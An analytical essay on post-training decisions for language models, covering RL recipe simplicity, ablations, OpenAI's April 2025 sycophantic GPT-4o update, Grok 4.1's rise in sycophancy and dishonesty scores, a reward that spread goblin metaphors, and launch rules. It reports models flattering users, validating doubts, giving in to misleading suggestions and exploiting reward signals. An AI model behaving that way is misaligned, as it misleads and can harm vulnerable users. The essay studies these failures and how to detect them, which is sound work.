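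Microsoft AI's refusal to distil other companies' models is harder to count as a choice for simplicity, because it made the recipe less dependent on outsiders but added parts to it. MAI-Thinking-1 had to learn to reason from scratch, so keeping training stable over thousands of RL steps became a central problem. To solve it, Microsoft AI added two modifications to GRPO and a way to restart after a crash by training a fresh checkpoint on the model's own earlier answers.

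The 97 per cent cut-off is the closest match in post-training to the tokenizer decision. In other cases, choosing the simpler option did not reduce performance. When Microsoft AI chose which of the model's answers to reuse, random sampling worked better than picking the shortest ones or applying hand-made filters. LLM judges that scored style as 0, 1 or 2 worked better than judges with finer scales, and were harder for the model to exploit. But the company also chose the more complex option when it performed better. To keep the model's answers varied, it used a controller that adjusts the clip-higher limit after every step. The controller has its own target, step size and maximum, but it worked better than the usual method of adding a bonus for variety to the training objective.

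### Additions that failed to help

Most rejected additions don't work, so teams don't have to weigh a small gain against added complexity. Ettinger and colleagues tried overlong filtering for Olmo 3 and found no consistent improvement. They also tried a grader for puzzles and one for keeping to a set length, but neither helped later performance. They kept seven changes to GRPO, including two that removed parts of it: the penalty on drifting from the starting model and the division by the standard deviation.

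*Tülu 3* reports disappointing results from two methods. In online DPO, the model writes two new answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains on the pair. After 200,000 rounds of training on mathematics problems, GSM8K scores had barely moved and MATH scores had fallen. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers and then trains on the best. This helped a little, but the team left it out because the gains were too small for the compute it took.

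Overlong filtering shows why such a list is a poor guide for other teams. Answers that hit the length limit normally count as wrong, even if their reasoning was sound. The filter removes them from training instead. *UloRL* (2025), which trained models to write very long answers, reports that the filter made answers grow quickly, and that a graduated length penalty did no better than the simplest rule, marking these answers wrong, which the team used. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested the filter at every stage of RL and found that training went better without it in the last stage, where answers could reach 32,000 tokens. It also cites one team that saw no clear benefit at 8,000 tokens and another that credited the filter with helping models use longer limits later.

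Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many unfinished answers are sound reasoning that was cut off, so marking them wrong penalizes good reasoning. At 20,000, more of them are loops that would never have ended and should be marked wrong. The filter is therefore worth retesting whenever the limit changes, which adds to the work of keeping it in the recipe.

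### Simple RL recipes against complex ones

Liu and colleagues then combined the two techniques that had worked best on base models. They gave every token equal weight, and took the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This combination, called Lite PPO, outperformed both GRPO and the five-technique DAPO recipe on base models. On the smaller model, the other two recipes peaked and then collapsed. The comparison covers one family of models and excludes post-trained ones, for which RL of any kind added only about 2 per cent.

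*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) started from two small reasoning models distilled from larger ones. It trained each in a single stage of RL with the same fixed settings, for about 15 days on 32 GPUs. It rewarded only correct answers, with no length penalty, and did not filter problems by difficulty, but it kept the clip-higher technique. The scores below are averages over nine mathematics tests.

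| Starting model | Before RL | JustRL | More complex recipe | Estimated training tokens: JustRL, then the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2, nine stages) | 140 billion, then 280 billion |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA, staged hints) | 110 billion, then 260 billion |

He et al. conclude that the simple recipe does slightly better with half the compute. The scores support at least a tie, though the half-point difference could come from the training seed. The compute claim is shakier because it assumes that the other recipes threw away half of the problems they generated answers for. Without that assumption, the compute budgets are equal in the first row and 110 billion against 130 billion in the second. Matching a nine-stage recipe with equal compute would still be a strong result, because the simple recipe doesn't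 require anyone to choose when each stage ends.

The researchers then added two common refinements to the first model's recipe. With a penalty on answers near the length limit, the AIME 2024 score levelled off at 50 instead of 55, and adding a more forgiving answer checker lowered that to 45. They didn't test the checker alone, so the second drop may come from combining the two. The penalty also wasn't needed to shorten answers, since without it their average length fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 in the first 1,000 steps. The runs diverged only after about 2,000 steps, so both additions would have looked harmless in a short ablation.

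The Lite PPO and JustRL studies both used mathematics, where one reward covers nearly everything the researchers wanted. An assistant has to meet more requirements, and rewarding one can harm another. Microsoft AI found that LLM judges pushed its model towards longer answers with more formatting, and used the reward model and rule-based checks to counteract this. The two studies are good evidence against adding refinement after refinement to an RL algorithm, but they don't show how many rewards an assistant needs.

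### Why recipes keep growing

Small gains multiply, so eighteen changes that each make training 3 per cent more efficient would together make it 1.7 times as efficient, if they didn't interfere with one another. Microsoft AI reports nearly the same total, 1.69, for the changes it made between early and late versions of its base model, though in fewer and larger steps. But each new version at first used the hardware less efficiently, and engineers needed more than 20 optimizations to keep hardware efficiency above their target.

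The Olmo 3 team improved its RL software in the same way, adding three parts one at a time and measuring how fast the software generated answers after each addition.

| Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 version | 881 |
| + starting a new answer as soon as one finishes | 975 |
| + better coordination between processes | 1,358 |
| + updating the model without pausing generation | 2,949 |

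The first part's gain of 11 per cent hardly seemed worth the trouble, and an early version was slower than the code it replaced. But these decisions were easy because each test took two hours on two machines, the parts were meant to change speed and not behaviour, and they made all later experiments faster. A new reward is harder to decide on because it takes more computing to test, is meant to change behaviour, and does not speed up later experiments.

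Large companies also add parts to a recipe so that people can work at the same time. Microsoft AI trained its three specialist models separately "to enable parallel development". A single mixed run has fewer parts, but with 50 researchers, each would have to wait for the others' changes before testing their own.

Whether a small gain justifies a more complex recipe often depends on the size of the training run. A 3 per cent efficiency gain saves about 2,900 GPU-hours on a run of 100,000, far less than the 16,000 that each of Khatri and colleagues' leave-one-out tests took. On a run of 10 million GPU-hours, the same gain saves about 290,000, which can justify a lot of testing and maintenance. A small laboratory and a large one can therefore both be right to make different decisions based on the same result.

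He et al. would add complexity only after a simple baseline has failed in a specific way, though they allow that it may also help when compute is very short, when rewards are noisy or when a team wants to get past the current performance ceiling. The rule works well for fixes, because a team can test a fix by checking whether the fault goes away. It is less useful for a company already at the ceiling, where there is no fault to fix and the remaining gains are all small. In that case, the better candidates are components that engineers can turn off without changing the rest of the recipe and whose gains hold up on larger models.

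### Testing what to remove

A training stage that helps a small model can add little to a larger one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on chemistry models, describes a three-stage recipe with rejection sampling in the middle and DPO at the end. Skipping the middle stage cut an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 42.8 to 37.1. A 27-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 79.6 to 78.8, a loss that would no longer be significant at the usual threshold after correcting for even two comparisons. A team that reused the recipe on the larger model without repeating the ablation would keep generating and filtering answers for a gain of less than a point.

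The natural time to test removing parts of the recipe is when the base model changes, since much of the recipe needs retuning anyway. Teams can start with parts that overlap. For instance, Microsoft AI rewards its model for reasoning in English, but found that the 97 per cent cut-off was about as good at keeping out single foreign words. The reward may still be needed to prevent longer switches of language, and a training run without it would show whether it is.

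Removing several parts at once takes fewer runs than removing them one by one. If only one of 16 optional parts matters, halving the candidates with each run finds it in four runs instead of 16. Group removal can also expose two parts that provide the same gain, so that removing either one alone doesn't lower the score. The pruned recipe then needs its own comparison with the full one, because small losses can add up. Ten parts worth 0.2 points each would all look useless in a test with 0.4 points of noise, yet dropping all ten would lower the score by two points.

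Average scores are the wrong test for parts of a recipe that prevent rare failures. If a safeguard prevents a crash in one run out of 20, a single run without it will show no problem 95 per cent of the time. Engineers can instead try to cause the failure deliberately, for example by giving the model the kind of data that used to trigger it, and see whether the safeguard still makes a difference.

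## The decision to launch: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a team regretting changes it had included in a release. The update did well in tests, but it flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI published a post-mortem of the update on 2 May 2025. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the events in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on what the testers had noticed and how good the restored version was.

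### A reward from users' ratings

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal for RL based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's responses. It also trained the model on fresher data and changed how the model used memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations.

User ratings are attractive because they come from real use, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert is more doubtful about the thumbs-up and wonders who regularly clicks it. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-author of Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimization, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it's good, while a paid rater reading a stranger's plan doesn't.

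Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these marks one response at a time. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two responses. A mark on a single response also reflects the topic and the user's mood, but those effects largely cancel out when one person compares two answers to the same prompt.

Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

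An invented example shows how small changes can add up to this. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than an equally correct plain one. The ratings reward scores the flattering answer 0.2 points higher, and a second change adds another 0.2. With either change alone, the plain answer still scores 0.1 higher overall, so training reduces flattery. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, so training increases flattery. Tests of each change alone would not reveal this reversal.

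OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each reward, and neither account describes retraining the model without the ratings reward. That experiment would show whether the ratings reward was the main cause or one of several.

### What the tests could detect

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. But none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but hadn't made them part of the launch process.

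The A/B test was less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Tülu 3's score on IFEval is open to the same objection, since the team had written training data to match that test. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether they were right to approve.

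ChatGPT also had enough users to test for rarer harm. It had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model doubled that rate, an A/B test with about 34,000 users in each group would detect the increase four times out of five. But somebody has to look for the signs, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. A harm that takes weeks to develop would also need a longer trial.

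### The testers' objection

The update had good scores and did well in an A/B test, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether that alone was reason to hold the update back. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The newspaper's reconstruction adds details that make the decision harder to defend.

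| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| User trial | Users seemed to like the model | Among a handful of candidates, users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily |
| Testers' objection | The model felt slightly off, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations |
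| Cause | Several changes together weakened the main reward | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced responses | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

According to three employees, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for tone, created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI wrote while the events were fresh, but it had a motive to say that nobody had identified the fault, since ignoring a known fault would have been more embarrassing. The employees spoke months later, so hindsight may have influenced their accounts.

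If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly needed better ways to detect flattery. If they had already described the problem, OpenAI could have checked it by asking raters to count over-the-top praise in a few hundred answers from HH and from the current model. In that case, the failure was that OpenAI gave the testers' objection too little weight.

The reconstruction also shows that users' approval influenced the model twice. OpenAI trained candidates partly on what users liked, then picked the finalist that users liked best. Both steps favour flattery if users reward it.

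Four employees described the higher rate of daily return, but the reconstruction gives no figure for it. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Lambert rejected the idea that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He reported that the people leading behaviour training at several laboratories didn't have user retention "remotely on their radar". These claims are compatible, because researchers can train a model without thinking about retention while a product team uses retention to choose between candidates.

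OpenAI's spokesperson said that people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is often true. But in a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people for a month and surveyed more than 4,000 others, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. It does mean that a rise in daily use isn't by itself evidence that a new model is better for its users.

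Lambert also raises the possibility that the update was a far better assistant for most tasks and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't check this. Even if that's true, the same default model has to serve both kinds of use, and OpenAI said afterwards that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier.

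### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Saturday, The Decoder (2025) was reporting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised the update's personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", meaning it was too flattering. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

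OpenAI monitored the model for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system message, a fix that takes effect quickly but influences behaviour less than retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep. So in rolling back to GG, OpenAI again accepted a known fault in exchange for higher scores, though a milder fault than HH's.

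The GPT-4o update also shows a weakness in comparing each candidate only with the model it replaces. If every release is slightly more flattering than the last, no single comparison looks alarming. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well would reveal the gradual change.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised several changes.

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch. Testers' judgment could be enough, even if A/B results were good.
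- Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some updates would have an "alpha" phase in which volunteers gave feedback before launch.
- Offline evaluations and A/B tests would improve.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, contains the strongest evidence of a change. During post-training, OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline test for sycophancy, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

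OpenAI had thus gone from not measuring sycophancy to training models against it. The usual risk is that a model trained on a sycophancy score learns to avoid only the flattery its grader recognizes. The A/B figures are better evidence than the offline scores because they come from real conversations, but a similar grader may have produced both. OpenAI also continued to train on users' reactions. The router that chose which GPT-5 model answered a request learned partly from users' preferences and from when they switched models.

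OpenAI tested the behaviour of later models, though it may not have let the results block a launch. In August 2025, it made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that the model was too formal, and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In October, it published new evaluations that covered emotional reliance, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to the default model. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the promised alpha phase, although business partners with particular projects may not notice what an ordinary user would.

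The clearest reversal came in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini it had released less than a week earlier. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected more flagged content. OpenAI also corrected other faults of tone only after they had reached users. It launched GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, and 13 days later updated it to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May it gave GPT-5.5 Instant a less wordy style with fewer bulleted lists.

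In its model release notes between the rollback and May 2026, OpenAI didn't report any launch being blocked by a behaviour test. This is weak evidence that no launch was blocked, because a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. A published example would show that OpenAI's promise had changed a decision.

The promise to explain limitations is easier to check. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it listed known faults, including occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling adverts. The October 2026 entry for GPT-6 in the *ChatGPT release notes* covers features and availability but no limitations in the model's behaviour.

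### Grok 4.1: a sycophancy test that didn't stop the launch

Having a test doesn't settle whether to launch. In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 after using RL to improve its style and personality, with other AI models judging the responses. Over two weeks, the company gave unannounced early versions to a growing share of users and ran blind comparisons. Users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78 per cent of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). Grok 4.1 also took first place on LMArena's text leaderboard, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

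xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, reports two measures that got worse. The sycophancy test asks a question and adds a misleading suggestion from the user. The dishonesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes elsewhere.

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
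| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The dishonesty test has 1,000 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The rise of 0.06 with reasoning is probably real, but the rise of 0.03 without it could be chance. The sycophancy rate roughly tripled, which is much less likely to be chance. xAI reports that training against dishonesty and sycophancy reduced both, so the rates might have been higher without it, but xAI doesn't explain why it accepted the increase over Grok 4.

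OpenAI launched HH without measuring sycophancy, while xAI measured it in Grok 4.1, found an increase and launched anyway. The Grok test covers giving in to wrong suggestions, not praise or emotional validation, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.1 behaved like HH. But xAI's decision does show that a strong result with users can outweigh a poor result on a behaviour test, not just a tester's impression.

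### A personality reward that spread

OpenAI later withdrew another reward because of a stranger but less harmful habit. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch. The increase didn't seem alarming, and the company didn't look for the cause until it saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

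Most of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 66.7 per cent of them but only 2.5 per cent of all responses, so goblin mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same task without those words.

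OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. Even so, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward favours a playful response that happens to mention a goblin, the model writes more such responses, and some of them become SFT examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

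OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions. If a later model learns from text that a reward shaped, dropping the reward doesn't undo its effects, so a team also has to clean the data.

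The evidence is better than for the April update, because OpenAI measured directly what the reward favored and tracked the habit with and without the personality. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward, so the share of the problem that came from the reward is unknown. People noticed the habit long before it showed up in any score. The word "goblin" is easy to search for once somebody has complained about it, but no single word marks a slight increase in agreement with the user.

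### When users want what the makers are replacing

Testers and users have different tastes, so the April episode doesn't show that a company should simply trust its testers over its users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from most accounts with no deprecation period, according to the programmer Willison (2025). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within about a day Altman promised to bring the model back for paying customers. He later wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work "was a mistake", in a post quoted by Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025).

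*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work and about 27 per cent an emotional attachment to it; roughly a third described one or both. People had built routines around GPT-4o's quirks. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and many found GPT-5 less creative or less pleasant.

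Posts that described losing a choice were also more likely to mention users' rights, and Lai argues that the forced removal helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation, and people who write about a lost choice are likely to write about rights anyway.

The posts came from 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to Fortune (2025). They are good evidence of why some people cared, but not of how many did. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, which shows that the protest lasted. But even this larger sample doesn't show how many users cared, because a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o will mostly attract people who want to keep it.

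The protest doesn't show that OpenAI's testers had been wrong about HH. Users in August were defending a model that had gone back to GG's behaviour in April and may have changed since, and HH had been fully deployed for only a few days. The Model Behavior team had objected to excessive validation, not to warmth, and had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot. Still, some of what users missed may have been flattery, because the GPT-4o they wanted back scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement.

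Users' attachment to a behaviour suggests that it has value, but doesn't prove that it is good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Their reporting doesn't establish how many of these crises would have happened with a less agreeable model. Experts judged GPT-5 better at recognizing such crises, yet in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

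OpenAI tried to restore the warmth without the flattery. In November it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as "warmer by default", and let users choose tones such as "friendly" or "candid". A choice of tones suits different tastes better than a single default, but each tone needs its own testing, and the Nerdy personality shows that one tone's effects can spread beyond it.

Keeping the old model available also limits the damage if a team misjudges what users like, and it shows which model people choose. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, since only paying customers could choose it. If the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users reported in November, about 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Users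 protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal, having given them 15 days' notice. In May 2026, it gave users of GPT-4.5 a month's notice and users of o3 three months'.

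## Whether these decisions can follow rules and be audited

OpenAI's promise that testers could block a launch doesn't settle how strong an objection has to be, or how outsiders would know that one had succeeded. A company that wants to answer such questions can pursue three separate aims: making its decisions consistent, so that the same evidence leads to the same choice whoever is in charge; recording its reasons; and letting outsiders check them.

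Companies often make these decisions consistently, give reasons for them, or let outsiders check them, without doing the other two. A fixed formula makes decisions consistent even if nobody can justify its weights. OpenAI gave reasons in its post-mortem on GPT-4o, but only after the launch had failed. The Allen Institute for AI released enough of Olmo 3 for outsiders to rerun many of its tests, but it chose the final checkpoint partly on testers' impressions, which outsiders can't repeat.

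### Decision rules

Suppose a team has four release candidates. In this invented example, the testers find A and B too flattering and C too curt.

| Candidate | Average score | Flattering answers (per cent) | Do testers object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 73.5 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 72.8 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 71.0 | 4 | No |

The team could calculate a weighted total by subtracting a fixed amount from the score for each percentage point of flattery. If it subtracts 0.1, A comes first with 73.0. If it subtracts 0.3, C comes first with 71.3 and A drops to 71.0. A weighted total uses both measures, but a large enough gain in mathematics can offset any amount of flattery. Few people could say how many points in mathematics should offset one percentage point of flattery.

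Minimum standards rule out that exchange. Companies that run online experiments call the measures they protect this way guardrail metrics. For example, a shop testing a new page design might reject any version that loads more slowly, however much it sells. If the team limits flattery to 6 per cent, it rejects A and B and launches C, which scores higher than D.

A guardrail's wording can determine whether a worse model passes. Suppose the current model flatters in 5 per cent of its answers, and the team blocks a candidate only if it flatters significantly more. The team reads 200 answers from each model and finds flattery in 10 per cent of the candidate's. The candidate passes despite flattering twice as often, because the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance. Under this rule, a team can pass almost anything by testing less. It is safer to require good evidence that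 the rate has risen by less than, say, 2 points. A candidate that is no worse than the current model then needs about 1,500 answers from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Each extra guardrail also makes it more likely that a harmless candidate will be rejected. If a team has ten independent guardrails, and each wrongly fails 5 per cent of harmless candidates, 40 per cent of harmless candidates will fail at least one.

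Olmo 3's selection rule was mainly a ranking with tie-breaks. Suppose candidate A scores 1.2 points above C, and B scores between them, within 0.8 points of each. A is the most flattering and C the least. If the team treats every score within 0.8 points of the top one as a tie and picks the least flattering of the tied candidates, it launches B. If it instead compares candidates two at a time, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons, because B beats A and C beats B on the tie-break, but A beats C on score.

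If testers have a veto, the team must choose D, the only candidate they accept. A veto can block a model with a fault that no score measures, but it gives a complaint about curt replies the same weight as one about dangerous advice.

The team can therefore use the same table to justify launching any of the four candidates. A written rule still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the penalty, the limit or the tie margin, but it lets the team choose those numbers before it knows which candidate would benefit. For a general assistant, the easiest rule to defend seems to be one that applies guardrails on known harms and then ranks the remaining candidates by score. The team then needs a separate rule for objections about anything the guardrails don't measure.

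### When a tester's objection should block a launch

The value of a veto depends on how often testers are right. In another invented example, 5 per cent of candidates have a serious fault, and testers flag 60 per cent of the faulty candidates and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they flag 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged candidate therefore has a 30 in 125, or 24 per cent, chance of being faulty.

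Blocking a flagged candidate prevents a bad launch 24 per cent of the time and causes a needless delay 76 per cent of the time. It pays if

0.24 × cost of a bad launch > 0.76 × cost of a needless delay,

which means that a bad launch has to cost more than about 3.2 times as much as a needless delay. An update to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably meets that condition, but a small change to an internal tool may not.

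When testers raise no objection, 20 of the remaining 875 candidates are faulty, or 2.3 per cent. Blocking a candidate from this group makes sense only if a bad launch would be at least about 43 times as harmful as a delay. The testers' verdict should change the decision only when that ratio is between 3.2 and 43. Below 3.2, the team should launch even if the testers object, and above 43 it should hold back every candidate until it has better tests.

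The team can also investigate before deciding. Suppose a targeted test always gives the right answer and does a fifth as much harm as a delay. For a flagged candidate, testing is then much less harmful than blocking, which wastes 0.76 of a delay on average. It is also less harmful than launching if a bad launch does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a delay (0.2 / 0.24). When testers can describe a fault, as some of OpenAI's reportedly could with HH, the team should nearly always test for it first.

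Giving every individual a veto is much stricter. If ten testers each independently flag 10 per cent of sound candidates, 65 per cent of sound candidates will get at least one flag and be rejected. Requiring three flags reduces this to 7 per cent and still stops almost all the faulty candidates. A real panel would do worse, though, because colleagues with similar tastes don't judge independently.

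The hardest part is finding out the true rates. A company that blocks every flagged candidate never sees how those candidates would have behaved with users, so it can't tell which objections were right. To find out, it has to study some of the candidates it blocked, and it needs a record of what each tester said before anyone knew the outcome.

### What to record, and when

A usable record can fit on a page. The table shows one for an invented change to a preference dataset.

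| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | New conversation pairs will improve chat quality without making answers much longer |
| Threshold, set beforehand | Keep the pairs if AlpacaEval rises by at least 3 points, MATH falls by less than 1 and average length grows by less than 10 per cent |
| Runs | Two training seeds with the pairs and two without, each tested three times; one further run crashed |
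| Noise | About 0.7 points on AlpacaEval from testing, plus an unknown amount from the seeds |
| Scores | AlpacaEval +4.1, MATH −0.3, length +6 per cent |
| Behaviour findings | 11 of 200 answers open by praising the user, against 3 of 200 before |
| Dissent | One tester would keep the pairs because the praise is mild |
| Decision | Leave the pairs out, remove the praise from the data and try again |
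| Date for review | In six months, or when the next base model arrives |

A team may be right to leave out a change that met its threshold, and reviewers can see from the record that this was an exception. If the team keeps making exceptions because changes lead the model to praise users too much, it needs a guardrail that limits praise. If one senior researcher makes most of the exceptions, the team learns that its decisions depend partly on that person's judgment.

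The dissent entry would have been useful at OpenAI, where the company and its employees later disagreed about how clearly testers had described HH's flattery. A note written before the launch would have been better evidence than anyone's memory. The review date matters because decisions can become outdated. For example, a decision about overlong filtering may no longer hold when the limit on answer length changes.

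Scientists pre-register their studies by publishing a plan before collecting or analysing data, to avoid changing the question to fit the result. A full plan would suit post-training badly, because researchers can't know at the start which recipe they will choose. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar problem with predictive models and proposes two steps. Before training, researchers write down the problem, the data, the measures of success and the baselines. After training and validation, but before opening the test data, they write down their chosen method.

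A post-training team could use the same division, setting its measures and thresholds before the first run and finalizing the recipe before looking at the held-out suite. Some changes of plan are unavoidable, and *Implementing Adaptive Preregistration with Git and Github*, a guide to the practice in ecology, describes how to keep them visible. Each part of the plan gets its own numbered discussion page, where the analysts debate what to do as preliminary results arrive.

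### What outsiders can follow in Marin and Olmo 3

Marin, a laboratory that trains language models in public, already works much like this. It describes each experiment in an issue, a numbered and dated discussion page on GitHub. Its guidelines call for a summary of the experiment and a link to the issue at the top of the file that launches the runs. The question is therefore normally public before the results exist. Marin also keeps its failed experiments on record, while most laboratories leave theirs out of their reports.

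Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists the issue, the run data and a one-line conclusion for many experiments. The conclusion of one entry is that Llama 3's tokenizer is the best choice. Microsoft AI made a similar decision when it kept an existing tokenizer, but outsiders can inspect the runs behind Marin's choice.

Another entry shows why it helps to write the question down first. The researchers asked whether a deeper "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training, when the learning rate falls, would improve the model after SFT. The listed conclusion is that a certain penalty can keep the model's internal numbers from growing out of control during a deep cooldown. That may be a more useful finding, but it doesn't answer the original question, and readers can see this only because the list includes both the question and the conclusion.

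Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, Marin also registered a forecast that its loss (prediction error) would be 2.252, and the finished model did better (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Predicting a range would have been more informative, because a result well below the forecast also means that the forecast was wrong. Pre-training loss is unusually easy to predict because it follows smooth curves. Nobody has such a curve for whether testers will find a model flattering, so a post-training team could register a threshold for flattery but could not forecast it well.

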